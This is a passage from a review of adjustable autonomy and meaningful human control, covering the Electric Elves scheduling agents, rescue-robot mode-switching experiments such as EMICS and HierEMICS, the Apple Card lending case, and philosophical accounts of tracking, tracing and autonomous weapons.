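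Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, apply these ideas to a car that can drive itself only on some roads. One part of the software manages each handover. It tracks the time left, the last message it sent and the driver's probable state, which it estimates from imperfect sensors. It can send another message or abandon the handover and pull over. A second part plans the route, taking into account how likely a handover is to succeed at each point. In a longer version of the paper, Wray and colleagues tested the method on road data from ten cities.

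Their model's safety guarantee depends on the car always being able to abandon a handover safely by pulling over, so it does not hold on a road with nowhere to stop.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) considers the opposite direction, in which a person overrides a machine that hasn't asked for help. Its model assigns each takeover a penalty, for example for the mental effort of switching attention, and includes the probability that the person will use the power to override. An override is worthwhile when the expected benefit of human control is greater than the penalty divided by that probability. To use invented numbers again, suppose the penalty is 2 points. If the probability is one half, the expected benefit has to be more than 4 points. If the operator is tired and the probability is one fifth, it has to be more than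 10.

In a test of keeping a quadrotor drone at the right altitude, this method performed better than leaving either the human or the machine in control throughout. But Banik and Hovakimyan have not yet calibrated the override probability on real operators.

### Who sets the prices

All these models need numbers that nobody can simply look up. The Elves' designers chose the cost of a colleague's wasted time, the cost of moving a meeting and the value of a meeting without the user. They checked that small changes to these values made little difference to Friday's behaviour. Around other values, small changes could alter it a great deal, especially changes to the value of the meeting. Banik and Hovakimyan also say that designers can influence when control is transferred by adjusting the costs.

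A system can learn some of the numbers from experience. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that most planning approaches assume that a model of human and machine performance is known, although such a model may not exist or may become outdated. It describes a system that improves its controller while it works, partly by learning from human demonstrations, and so needs less help over time. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) designed a system that learns how competent it is at each level of autonomy and weighs this against the cost of human assistance.

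Learning of this kind can improve an estimate of how often a user replies within five minutes, but it doesn't determine how much ten minutes of a junior colleague's time should count compared with ten minutes of the director's. That is a judgement about whose interests matter and by how much. It affects tracking, the condition that a system should respond to the relevant people's reasons, because Friday responded to its users' reasons only as far as the designers had weighted them correctly.

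Friday also decided whether to consult its user. Users could still change a meeting themselves, but a user who didn't know that a decision was pending had no reason to step in. After finding that some users wanted more influence, the researchers partly corrected this by adding a tool that let users forbid or require particular actions. Some users prohibited moving meetings to lunchtime. Users could also require Friday to ask them whenever they were in the office at the time of a meeting. Prohibitions took priority over a plan's calculated value, which depended on values the designers had set.

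Such rules left most decisions to the software. Ten rules pooled from all the users ruled out 1,180 of 2,760 possible situations, and no single user was willing or able to supply that many rules. The model also treated each decision in isolation, although users are less likely to answer any question quickly when an agent sends many at once. Scerri and colleagues left that problem to future work. They also left out reversible decisions, where Friday could act immediately and the user could undo the result later.

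Responsibility was unusually easy to assign in this office. Tambe and his colleagues helped design the assistants, knew their weaknesses, and attended the meetings that the assistants rescheduled. At least one person therefore both understood the system and was responsible for it, as the tracing condition requires. If another office bought the same software, the people who chose the values it assigns to staff time would not work there, and the staff might not even know that it assigns such values.

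Even the original users changed their habits to suit the software. Some came to meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday concluded that they were late and postponed the meeting. Others felt they had less privacy now that their location was always on the web. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a later retrospective, lists privacy, the social norms of the office and adjustable autonomy among the project's main lessons.

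## Rescue robots: who should switch the mode?

Friday's users only had to answer a question, but somebody who takes over a robot may drive it for several minutes before handing it back. The robot and its surroundings can change a great deal in the meantime, so handing back control is risky too. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues at NASA's Johnson Space Center described this problem in 1997 in *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*. They were designing robots that do routine work on their own in space and leave the difficult steps to a person. If the person forgets to secure a fastener, the robot will carry on as though it were secure. A more common problem would be a tool left at a slightly different angle from the one the robot's software expects.

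Their remedy was to keep the robot's monitoring software running while a person is in control. Software that checks whether the robot has finished a step can also check whether a human has. In one example, a robot on a simulated space station has to pick up a light with its left arm, and the operator takes over for this step. She closes the right hand by mistake, and it picks up a fire extinguisher. The robot doesn't go on to the next step, because its software is still waiting for the left hand to close. Once she has corrected the mistake, the software also scans the right arm, in case it has picked something up, and records that the right hand is holding the extinguisher.

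Scanning everything after each handover would be too slow, so designers have to work out beforehand what a person is likely to change. The person has to tell the robot about any changes that no sensor can detect.

### When only the operator can switch

After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, workers with brief training drove robots through the buildings for hours while wearing protective suits. The robots had some autonomous functions, but according to Chiou and colleagues, people used them only by remote control because of a lack of trust.

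Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues at the University of Birmingham tested whether operators do better when they can switch modes (*Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, 2016). Participants drove a simulated robot through a maze and back under three arrangements: only a joystick, only self-navigation to a chosen destination, and human-initiative control, which let them switch between the two with a button.

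The researchers impaired first the robot and then the operator, in different parts of the maze. They added random noise to the robot's laser range finder, so the robot had trouble locating itself and avoiding obstacles. They gave the operator ten cards, each showing two three-dimensional shapes, and asked whether the shapes were identical or mirror images. They told participants to give the cards priority, because people in a pilot study who were free to divide their attention had ignored the cards or guessed.

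Twenty-three people provided usable data, and each tried all three arrangements. The table shows the averages. The workload score comes from NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate demands such as mental effort and frustration. A higher score means more workload.

| | Remote control only | Self-navigation only | Operator can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 429.6 s | 483.9 s | 413.6 s |
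| Collisions | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Workload | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |
| Time per set of cards | 41.7 s | 39.5 s | 39.3 s |

Operators were faster when they could switch modes than under either fixed arrangement, and had as few collisions as when the robot navigated itself. Most collisions under remote control happened while operators were trying to drive and do the cards at once. There were no statistically significant differences in card times or card errors between the three arrangements. Participants found switching "more stressful and demanding" than leaving the robot to navigate, but also "more fun", and many preferred it.

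The maze favoured switching because the noise and the cards never came at the same time, so either the operator or the robot was always fit to drive. The experiment shows that trained people can recognise and use such chances to switch, but not how often they arise in a collapsed building.

Human-initiative control also has a weakness. The operator most needs to hand over the driving when something else is taking up her attention, which is also when she is least likely to think of the button. She may also be unable to switch modes because she has lost her connection to the robot or been injured.

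### How the switching software decides

To deal with these cases, Chiou and colleagues built the Expert-guided Mixed-Initiative Control Switcher, or EMICS. It works as follows:

1. The operator sets a destination. A route planner, the "expert" in the name, calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards it. The planner's map leaves out unexpected obstacles and sensor noise, so its answer is optimistic.
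2. EMICS subtracts the robot's actual forward speed from the planner's speed. The difference is the error.
3. EMICS smooths the error, so that a brief pause doesn't count for much.
4. If the smoothed error is large and the robot is not reversing, EMICS switches to whichever mode is not in use. It makes an exception for reversing because a robot that is backing up is probably getting out of a tight spot.

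The smoothing in the third step uses the formula

Eₜ = 0.06 × eₜ + 0.94 × Eₜ₋₁

where eₜ is the latest error and Eₜ is the smoothed error. Each new reading therefore contributes 6 per cent. The latest error can be at most 0.1 metres per second, which is its value when the robot stands still. If a robot that has been moving well stops for five readings, the smoothed error rises to about 0.027, which counts as small. It takes about 20 readings in a row to reach the region of 0.07, where EMICS begins to treat the error as large.

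To choose these settings, Chiou and colleagues replayed the robot's movements from the 2016 experiment, tried many combinations of values, and kept the one whose switches came closest to those the operators had made. They penalised any predicted switch more than five seconds from a real one. An early version with a simple cut-off switched far too often in a pilot test, so they replaced the cut-off with fuzzy logic, in which the categories overlap and an error can be partly medium and partly large.

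When EMICS detects that the robot is making poor progress, it gives control to the other party. It assumes that this party can solve the problem, without calculating who would drive better, and that the operator is willing to accept the change. At each switch, the operator hears an alarm and a spoken message and sees a notice on the screen.

### Two tests with different results

The first test used the same simulated maze, and 16 of the original participants returned. Each drove once with mixed-initiative control and once with machine-initiative control. The researchers compared these runs with the same participants' human-initiative runs from seven months earlier.

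The second test used a real robot in a university building. Twelve volunteers, eight of whom had taken part in the first test, searched three areas by remote camera. In each, they had to find a hazard sign and a victim, represented by a toy meerkat if alive or a teddy bear if dead. After each area, they marked their finds on a floor plan. A box not on the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and one office had weak Wi-Fi.

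| | Time to finish | Workload | Mode switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulated maze** | | | |
| Only the operator switches | 418.5 s | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Only EMICS switches | 392.3 s | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Either switches | 374.2 s | 33.2 | 13.6 |
| **Real building** | | | |
| Remote control only | 366.3 s | 38.9 | none |
| Only the operator switches | 327.9 s | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Either switches | 349.5 s | 29.9 | 15.1 |

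In the simulation, mixed-initiative control was the fastest, and participants also did the cards faster than in their human-initiative runs. The numbers of collisions and card errors did not differ significantly. One participant said the cards were easier because "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful".

This is weak evidence for EMICS, however, because the human-initiative runs all came first, and participants had since practised with the maze, the robot and the cards. EMICS also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average mixed-initiative run, and none for four of the 16 participants, so it is hard to credit it with the 44-second gain. The machine-initiative runs are better evidence that EMICS switched sensibly. Participants could not change the mode in those runs, yet they finished faster than before with only about three switches.

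Operators seem to have switched modes partly out of habit. Those who switched often in the human-initiative runs also switched often when EMICS could help (a correlation of 0.85), and frequent switching was not associated with better results.

In the real building, the researchers varied the order of the three arrangements so that practice did not favour any one of them. Human-initiative control was clearly faster than remote control. The mixed-initiative time fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. Participants rated remote control as more work than human-initiative control, but their ratings of human-initiative and mixed-initiative control did not differ significantly. Collisions were rare, and the arrangements made no detectable difference to the floor plans. With 12 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

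### Conflict for control

The problem in the building seems to have been that the operator and the software repeatedly overrode each other, which Chiou and colleagues call conflict for control. With mixed-initiative control, the total number of switches rose from about nine to 15 per run, although EMICS itself made only 3.4 of them. Chiou and colleagues attribute much of the increase to this conflict.

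A typical conflict began when an operator drove up to a hazard sign to read it. The destination in the software was still the centre of the room, so the robot was making no progress by the planner's standard. The error grew, and EMICS switched to self-navigation. The operator, who hadn't finished reading, switched back. Similar conflicts occurred at the doorway that the box had narrowed. After each switch, EMICS waited a couple of seconds before it could act again, but this delay was too short to stop the conflict from recurring.

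EMICS cannot distinguish an operator who has neglected the robot from one who has changed her mind about where it should go, because both produce a large error. In terms of the tracking condition, when the operator changed her mind, EMICS was responding to a reason she no longer had. She could always take back control, but could not keep it long enough to finish what she was doing.

Participants said they generally trusted EMICS, but some felt that it stopped them from driving freely. Others thought it unnecessary because pressing the button themselves was easy enough. Runs in which EMICS switched more often took longer. The conflicts may have slowed people down, or EMICS may have intervened more often for people who were already struggling.

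### Software that watches the operator

Giving the software more information about the operator can reduce such conflicts. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) added two sources of information to EMICS and called the result HierEMICS. One program uses a webcam to estimate the angle of the operator's head and determine whether she is facing the screen. Another uses the robot's distance and angle to each possible destination to estimate where she wants to go, and then judges whether she is exploring something of interest.

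HierEMICS has seven rules in order of importance and follows the first one that applies. If the operator is looking away and the robot is navigating by itself, the mode stays the same. If she is looking away while the robot is moving under remote control, the software takes over. If she is facing the screen and exploring, it leaves her in control however slow her progress is. It uses the error only when none of these rules applies.

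Thirteen people tried both versions in a simulated disaster site, where they had to inspect five points of interest and solve shape puzzles. Experimenters counted an average of 9.9 conflicts with EMICS and 4.8 with HierEMICS, and the participants' own counts fell by a similar amount. The software switched modes about half as often with HierEMICS. Collisions fell from 1.23 to 0.23 per run, and ten people had none with HierEMICS, compared with five with EMICS. (The paper gives the p-value for collisions as 0.23, which would not be significant, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.023.) Participants blamed conflict for most of their collisions with EMICS. Completion time and overall workload did not change significantly.

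HierEMICS still produced about one conflict a minute. Panagopoulos and colleagues also had no condition in which only the operator could switch modes, so their experiment shows that HierEMICS is better than EMICS but not that it is better than manual switching. The webcam can detect that the operator is facing the screen, but not whether she is following what the robot is doing. If self-navigation is failing while she looks away, the rules leave the robot in that mode instead of making it stop and wait for her.

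Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, tried to avoid conflicts by switching modes before trouble started. Their software divides the route into stretches, looks up how well the robot has performed around similar hazards in each mode, and chooses the better mode for the next stretch. In a simulation with 14 usable participants, experimenters counted 2.2 conflicts per run, compared with 6.4 for EMICS. Total time and workload did not differ significantly, but participants spent more time driving by hand and took about 2.5 seconds longer over each shape puzzle. The researchers had also matched the stretches to known hazards in advance, which nobody could do for a building that has just collapsed.

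Nine of the 14 participants preferred the new software and four had no preference. The other preferred EMICS because its "silly mistakes" were easy to identify and correct, whereas the new software might make "smarter mistakes that are harder to detect". This is only one person's opinion, but it raises a problem for the whole approach, since fewer conflicts could mean either that the software is right more often or that operators have stopped noticing when it is wrong.

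### Trust and the feeling of being in charge

*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) examines how operators' attitudes change with experience. Ten people used mixed-initiative control with EMICS and ten used human-initiative control. Each drove the same simulated course five times and filled in a questionnaire after every run.

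In the mixed-initiative group, operators' trust in the robot rose from 4.6 to 4.9 on a five-point scale, and their trust in their own ability rose from 3.75 to 4.5. Their ratings of how well they and the robot understood each other's intentions rose from 4.15 to 4.8. The human-initiative group's ratings rose slightly but not significantly, and the two groups did not differ on average over all five runs. Mixed-initiative operators who reported better understanding finished faster and switched modes less often. This fits the idea that people learn to work with such software, although people who drive well may simply feel that they understand it.

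The "locus of control" in the title is a personality trait, a person's general belief about whether events depend on their own actions or on forces such as luck. It does not measure how much control someone felt over the robot. In the human-initiative group, people who believed more strongly in their own influence trusted the robot less. The mixed-initiative group showed no such link. Everyone in the sample had an average or strong belief in their own influence, so the study does not show how people with a weak belief would behave.

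The closest evidence on feeling in charge is informal. People reported greater engagement in 2016 when they had the button, and people complained about restricted driving in the real building. Both suggest that people value being able to switch modes and dislike losing control in the middle of a task.

### One supervisor and 200 robots

Mixed-initiative control did better in an earlier experiment at Brigham Young University. Each participant supervised 200 simulated robots looking for five missing hikers (Hardin and Goodrich, 2009, *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*). The robots found objects, and the participant decided whether each one came from a hiker's backpack.

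Hardin and Goodrich compared three arrangements. In "adaptive autonomy" (machine-initiative), the robots chose where and how closely to search, and the supervisor only classified objects. In "adjustable autonomy" (here meaning human-initiative), only the supervisor changed how independently the robots worked. In the mixed-initiative version, the supervisor could send robots anywhere, and after searching there they chose the next area themselves.

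In a first experiment with 12 people, the arrangements made no significant difference to the number of hikers found, even when the researchers doubled the number of irrelevant objects. In a second experiment with 18 people, the researchers slowed the robots down and made them half as likely to notice things. The probability of success, which combines where the robots searched and how likely they were to spot somebody, was highest under mixed initiative, at about 57 per cent, followed by human-initiative and then machine-initiative control. Mixed-initiative and human-initiative control tied for the most hikers found.

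Each of the other arrangements had a weakness. Robots left to themselves covered almost 90 per cent of the ground but did not concentrate on the promising parts. Robots that depended on the supervisor stood idle 18 per cent of the time, because the supervisor was busy or hadn't noticed they had finished. Supervisors also took longest to classify objects under this arrangement, an average of 923 steps of simulated time, compared with 550 under mixed initiative and 163 when they had nothing else to do.

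These results depend partly on the changes between the two experiments. The first used detection rates from search-and-rescue experts. The second altered those rates, and Hardin and Goodrich acknowledge that the new ones were less realistic and made human guidance matter more.

The contrast with Birmingham still makes sense, because the two kinds of software take the initiative at different moments. EMICS takes control of a robot from someone who is using it, while the searching robots mostly acted on their own when they would otherwise have been idle. A supervisor who disagreed with what some of them were doing could redirect those while the rest kept searching, whereas Birmingham had only one robot. Hardin and Goodrich list three requirements for success: people and robots with complementary abilities, robots that can make progress without waiting for instructions, and an interface that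 lets one person direct many robots quickly. Redirecting robots could still be inefficient, as supervisors often sent them to distant areas when others were closer.

### What the experiments measured

The most consistent result is that operators do better when they can switch modes than when they have only a joystick. They also reported less workload, and both findings held in the simulated maze and the real building. The benefit of letting software switch modes too is less certain. With one robot, practice may explain its clearest advantage over switching by the operator alone, and that advantage disappeared in the building. Software switching may still be worth having as a backup for an operator who is injured or cut off, but none of the EMICS experiments tested that.

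The evidence is also narrow. Most participants in Birmingham were young people from the university, and most robots were simulated. In their review of robots with arms, Contreras and colleagues found about ten times as many search results for "shared autonomy" as for "variable autonomy". They also point out that researchers in that field still measure mental workload mainly by asking people.

In the simulated tests, people reported the lowest workload when only EMICS could switch the mode and when the robot did all the navigating, which were the conditions that gave them the least control. A lower workload therefore doesn't mean that the operator has more control. An operator who has stopped watching the robot would probably report a low workload too.

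None of these experiments measured responsibility. Ramesh and colleagues told participants that neither they nor the software had final authority over the mode, which is a reasonable way to study cooperation. On a real mission, the software might take over mid-manoeuvre, the operator might take back control a second later, and the robot might then hit an injured person. A log would show that the operator was driving at the moment of impact, but not whether she had had time to prevent the collision, or whether she or the people who chose the settings were to blame. Researchers working with firefighting robots have tried to measure meaningful control directly, but the rescue-robot studies recorded times, collisions, conflicts and opinions.

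## Does the power to set the level amount to meaningful human control?

The operators in the Birmingham experiments could take back control of their robot at any time, but nobody tested whether this ability gave them meaningful control. Methnani and colleagues argue that well-designed variable autonomy ensures meaningful human control of AI systems in general, including software that makes decisions about people who never see its controls.

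### The argument in three steps

Their argument starts from what an adjustable system needs in order to work:

1. An adjustable system works only if its designers have made explicit who may take over which task, when and why. Control has to pass to somebody during operation. The designers must therefore decide beforehand which people and programs can do each task, and what each of them needs to know to notice that a transfer is due.
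2. Making this explicit produces responsibility, accountability and transparency. People know their duties in advance, somebody can explain and justify what happened afterwards, and each person can get the information their role requires. An operator and a developer, for example, would see different views of the same system.
3. Together, these give people meaningful control. The system can respond to the relevant people's reasons, as tracking requires. An investigator can also follow an outcome back to a person who understood the system and accepted responsibility for it, as tracing requires.

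The city purchasing office described earlier shows why the first step is attractive. Its administrator let an agent make payments, and the supervisor may not have known. If the office had first had to write down who could restrict the agent, for which tasks and on what information, somebody would probably have noticed that the supervisor might not know what the agent was allowed to do.

### The Apple Card

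Methnani and colleagues discuss Apple's credit card, which New York's financial regulator began investigating in November 2019, three months after its launch. Goldman Sachs supplied the system that made the lending decisions. Customers complained that it gave men much higher credit limits than their wives, some of whom had better credit scores. Those who appealed were told that an algorithm had made the decision and that they could not challenge it. Apple's representatives couldn't explain the results because they could not see inside Goldman's system. Customers had to wait six months before they could appeal.

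In its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services did not find unlawful discrimination. It found that women and men with similar credit characteristics had generally received similar results, and that the decisions people had complained about were lawful and explainable. It did criticise the customer service and a perceived lack of transparency. Goldman's decisions may therefore have been defensible, but customers could not reach anyone who could justify them. Methnani and colleagues conclude that the arrangement failed both the tracking and tracing conditions.

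Under their proposal, Apple and Goldman would have assigned everyone's role before launch. An appeal would have gone to a named person who could inspect the relevant part of the system and explain the decision. If the decision turned out to be biased, people could have taken over from the algorithm, decided the case themselves and looked for the same fault in other applications.

Methnani and colleagues consider other remedies. Retraining the algorithm on more representative data would not catch every fault, regular audits take a lot of work, and neither would have given a customer an answer. Having a person check every application would cost too much.

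### What adjustability adds

Two imaginary lenders show that this remedy depends more on handling complaints than on varying the algorithm's autonomy. At the first lender, an algorithm decides every application and its level of autonomy never changes. A trained officer handles complaints, can see why the algorithm decided as it did, and must explain or overturn the decision within a week. At the second, a manager can switch the algorithm at any moment between deciding alone and only making suggestions, but nobody handles complaints. A customer with an unfair credit limit would be better off at the first lender, although only the second has variable autonomy.

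A defender could reply that the officer takes control from the algorithm whenever she overturns a decision, so the first lender has variable autonomy too. But any decision that a person can reverse on appeal would then count as variable autonomy, and the proposal would amount to recommending a good appeals process. Researchers already study such processes under the name "contestable AI". *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) includes a requirement from that field that the people who respond to requests for review have the authority and capability to change earlier decisions.

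The companies' own remedy also concerned appeals. According to Banking Dive, they changed the six-month rule and tried to make their decisions more transparent. A separate federal case over the card showed that assigning the task of handling complaints is not enough either. In 2024 the two companies agreed to pay more than $89 million after the US consumer finance regulator said they had misled customers and mishandled disputes, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Goldman, Apple to Pay $89 Million After CFPB Card Probe* (2024).

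The first step of the argument is also weak because a system can be adjustable without having explicit roles, even if variable autonomy works *well* only when roles are explicit. Designers can install a switch and leave the roles vague, as in the Birmingham experiment where neither the operator nor the software had final authority.

In the Apple case, adjustability does have one advantage over an appeals process, which helps only people who complain. Suppose the complaints officer discovers that the algorithm misjudges people who share a bank account. Besides hearing appeals, a lender with variable autonomy could require human approval in all such cases until engineers had repaired the algorithm, and so protect people who never thought of complaining.

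The last step, from accountability to control, is also doubtful. A company could keep perfect records, name everyone responsible and fully explain a harmful decision that nobody had been able to stop. This would satisfy an investigator, but it would not show that anyone had control at the time.

### A driver with every switch

The driver of the motorway car can start the steering function, stop it, or grab the wheel. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) argue that this authority over what they call dual-mode vehicles is not enough for meaningful human control.

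Traffic psychologists often divide driving into three tasks: planning the trip, choosing manoeuvres, and operating the wheel and pedals. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this model sets too low a standard for control, because a person could count as in control of a car merely because it was going where she had asked. It also leaves out everyone except the driver.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add the idea, from the philosophy of action, that a single act can have several nested explanations. For example, a car turns right because the driver wants to leave the motorway. She wants to leave because she is going home, and she is going home because she wants an early night before work. They place such reasons on a proximity scale according to how closely each influences what the system does. Proximal reasons are simple and usually close in time to the behaviour. Distal reasons are more general,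 and many belong to people outside the car.

| Place on the scale | Example | Whose reason it typically is |
|---|---|---|
| Most proximal | Steer right now | The driver's |
| Further away | Get home safely | The driver's |
| Most distal | Obey the law and help crash victims | Lawmakers' and society's |

Only the order of the reasons matters. A command to steer a vehicle on Mars is a more proximal reason than the purpose of the mission, even though the vehicle may obey it 14 minutes after somebody on Earth sends it.

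The driver's switches make the car respond to her proximal reasons; for example, it slows down when she brakes. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the car would have slowed if the driver had braked, but it could not respond to his more distal intention to arrive safely. It didn't detect the lorry ahead. It also couldn't recognise that he was unable to step in, and it couldn't pull over by itself. A car that could do these things would have more autonomy and respond to more of its driver's reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore conclude that more automation can produce more human control, provided it responds to the relevant reasons.

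To show how a car could choose between conflicting reasons, they suggest two rules:

- Respond to a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one.
- Among the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

In the first story, Lucy insists on driving herself home through thick fog. The car lets her, but swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen, because her intention to go straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely. In the second, John reaches the same wreck on autopilot and doesn't want to stop, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to help, because his legal duty to the victims is more distal than his wish to go home.

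John has lost the power to set the level of autonomy, but on this theory his car may be under more meaningful human control, because it responds to the reasons of lawmakers and of society. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they aren't campaigning for cars like John's, and that other rules could give drivers more freedom. They expect reasonable people to disagree about which reasons should come first. Their analysis still shows that the people who can set the level of autonomy may not be the people who have meaningful control.

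Always putting distal reasons first also has a drawback, because the machine's record of them can be out of date. That is why the Birmingham software took control of the robot from operators who had stopped to read a hazard sign. A manual override lets people correct the machine when its record of what they want is wrong. This is a good argument for giving operators some power over the level, but it doesn't show that their choice should always take priority.

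Dual-mode cars can also fail the tracing condition. The manufacturer may know what the car can't do and how badly people monitor it, but pass responsibility to drivers through the terms and conditions. If the driver accepts that responsibility but overestimates the car, or her own ability to take over quickly, nobody has both the understanding and the responsibility. Giving her another way to take over would not fix this, and the manufacturer could cite it as evidence that she was in charge. Either she has to learn what the manufacturer knows, through training and practice, or the manufacturer has to accept more of the responsibility.

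### Which reasons count

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that the proximity scale consists of intentions, plans and goals, which are not the same as reasons. He distinguishes a motivating reason, which is why somebody acts, from a normative reason, which is a fact that counts in favour of the act. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain, but it is going to stay dry, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative reason.

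Someone setting a level of autonomy can make the same mistake. Suppose a driver turns on the steering function because she believes it can cope with roadworks, but it can't. The car did what she wanted, so it responded to her motivating reason. But the function's inability to cope was a reason not to turn it on, and a car that tracked normative reasons would have refused or warned her. A switch makes the machine follow its user's judgement, even when that judgement is wrong.

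Veluwenkamp's main argument comes from the theory of responsibility that tracking is based on. An addict who takes a drug is responding to a motivating reason, her desire for it. The theory holds that she isn't in control, because she can't respond to the good reasons she has for stopping. Veluwenkamp concludes that responding to motivating reasons isn't enough for control, and that the scale should run from proximal to distal *normative* reasons.

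This is consistent with the earlier example of a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack and still has meaningful control. Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires only that a person's decision-making can respond to good reasons, even if it sometimes doesn't, and the commander could have obeyed the law but chose not to.

Veluwenkamp's account of what tracking should mean is convincing, but it is harder to implement and test. Engineers can record what a driver intended, but to program a car with the facts that count for or against an action, they have to rely on somebody's judgement of those facts, which may also be wrong.

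His second argument concerns blame. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that all moral reasons are the same for everyone. If a crash would cause suffering, that is a reason for the driver, the designer and the regulator alike to prevent it. On such a theory, the fact that a car responded to the relevant reasons does not reveal whose control it was under, so tracking can't determine who is responsible. Veluwenkamp sees three ways out:

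- reject theories of this kind, although many philosophers hold them;
- return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, and find a new justification for doing so;
- let tracing alone determine who is responsible.

He prefers the third. If he is right, the assigned roles in Methnani and colleagues' proposal matter more for responsibility than the switch does, since a person does not become responsible for a machine merely because it follows her reasons.

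### Control without a switch

Some philosophers argue that people can have meaningful control over a machine they can't adjust once it is running. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, defends this view for weapons that nobody can guide or recall after launch. He starts with an office thermostat that uses sensors to keep the room at a temperature that feels right to him. Suppose he can change the setting only in the morning, and one morning he forgets that a colleague who gets ill in cold rooms is coming to a meeting. Wood says that he still controls the thermostat but has used that control badly.

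People can similarly limit a weapon before launch by choosing its range and ammunition, the place and time of the attack, and the features it must detect in a target. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from heavy farm machinery. Its users could keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out on their machines. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. In his view, meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop. They must also be competent, which means knowing the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do.

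Wood also describes the reverse case, in which a person has full authority but no meaningful control. Some armed forces use AI to recommend targets and leave the decision to a human. An analyst who approves whatever the software recommends has the final say over every strike but is no longer making the decisions. Wood calls such software "will-offloading", as opposed to "will-extending" systems, which carry out decisions a person has made. Which kind a system is depends partly on design and training, so the same program could be will-extending for one analyst and will-offloading for another.

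One difficulty for Wood's view is that the facts may change after launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar. During that time, the enemy could move a radar next to a school or hospital. Wood replies that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, and that people control their actions but not every outcome. He accepts that longer delays will probably require more precautions, and his argument doesn't cover weapons that continue to learn in the field.

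A bullet reaches its target in about a second, though, while the Harpy can fly for hours, which leaves much more time for the situation to change. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore accept limits set in advance only if they are so tight that a person has in effect chosen the target, as when a crew fires several missiles at one particular line of tanks. They don't accept a missile that searches an area and picks its own target. The British air force's Brimstone anti-tank missile once worked only in this way. It didn't comply with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the air force had it modified to let people select the targets.

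### Rules that fix the level

Amoroso and Tamburrini don't want operators to choose how much autonomy a weapon has. They give people three duties: to stop a malfunctioning weapon from harming civilians, to remain legally answerable for attacks, and to make the moral decisions about people's lives and property. An "if-then" rule then fixes the minimum human role that these duties require for each use of a weapon. The "if" part describes the mission and target, the surroundings, and how the weapon works. The "then" part specifies one of five levels, adapted from a scale by Noel Sharkey:

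| Level | Division of work | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses | By default |
| L3 | A program selects targets and a human must approve | Targets planned in advance, or places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a human can veto | Purely defensive use against objects, such as incoming missiles |
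| L5 | No human involvement after activation | Never |

States would have to agree on each exception to the default. Amoroso and Tamburrini want international rules because national policies are easy to change. A US directive restricts autonomous weapons but lets senior officials override the restrictions, so a weapon that fails a legal review today could pass one later.

Under this model the level varies from one use to another. The operator can't lower the human role below the minimum, though the rules could let her take more control than they require. Increasing a machine's autonomy carries different risks from reducing it, but Methnani and colleagues treat the power to do either as one thing. A rule can prevent a commander in a hurry from skipping the approval step without stopping anyone from calling off an attack. Reducing autonomy can also be dangerous, since John's attempt to take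 back control of his car would have left crash victims without help.

Fixed rules also have weaknesses, because they depend on an agreement that military powers have resisted and nobody can list every situation in advance. A person with a veto can also fail to use it. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that people tend to trust a machine too much when their only task is to override decisions it has already made, and that very fast weapons could leave them with only "the illusion of meaningful human control".

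### Ability, authority and responsibility

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can design for:

1. People have defined the situations in which the system can operate and those in which it morally *ought* to, and the system stays within these limits.
2. People and software have compatible pictures of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in control.
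3. The relevant people have the ability and the authority to control the system, so that they can act on their responsibility.
4. Each of the system's actions is linked to decisions by people who were aware of their moral responsibility.

They consider all four necessary, but not sufficient, and treat each as a matter of degree. The third includes a simple ordering:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

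Nobody should have authority over a task they are unable to do, or responsibility for one they have no authority over. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. A car that alerts its driver only at the last second reduces her ability to steer it to safety, however much authority she has. Likewise, a manager may have the final say over whom to hire, but he can't exercise it properly if he merely signs off on the software's recommendations.

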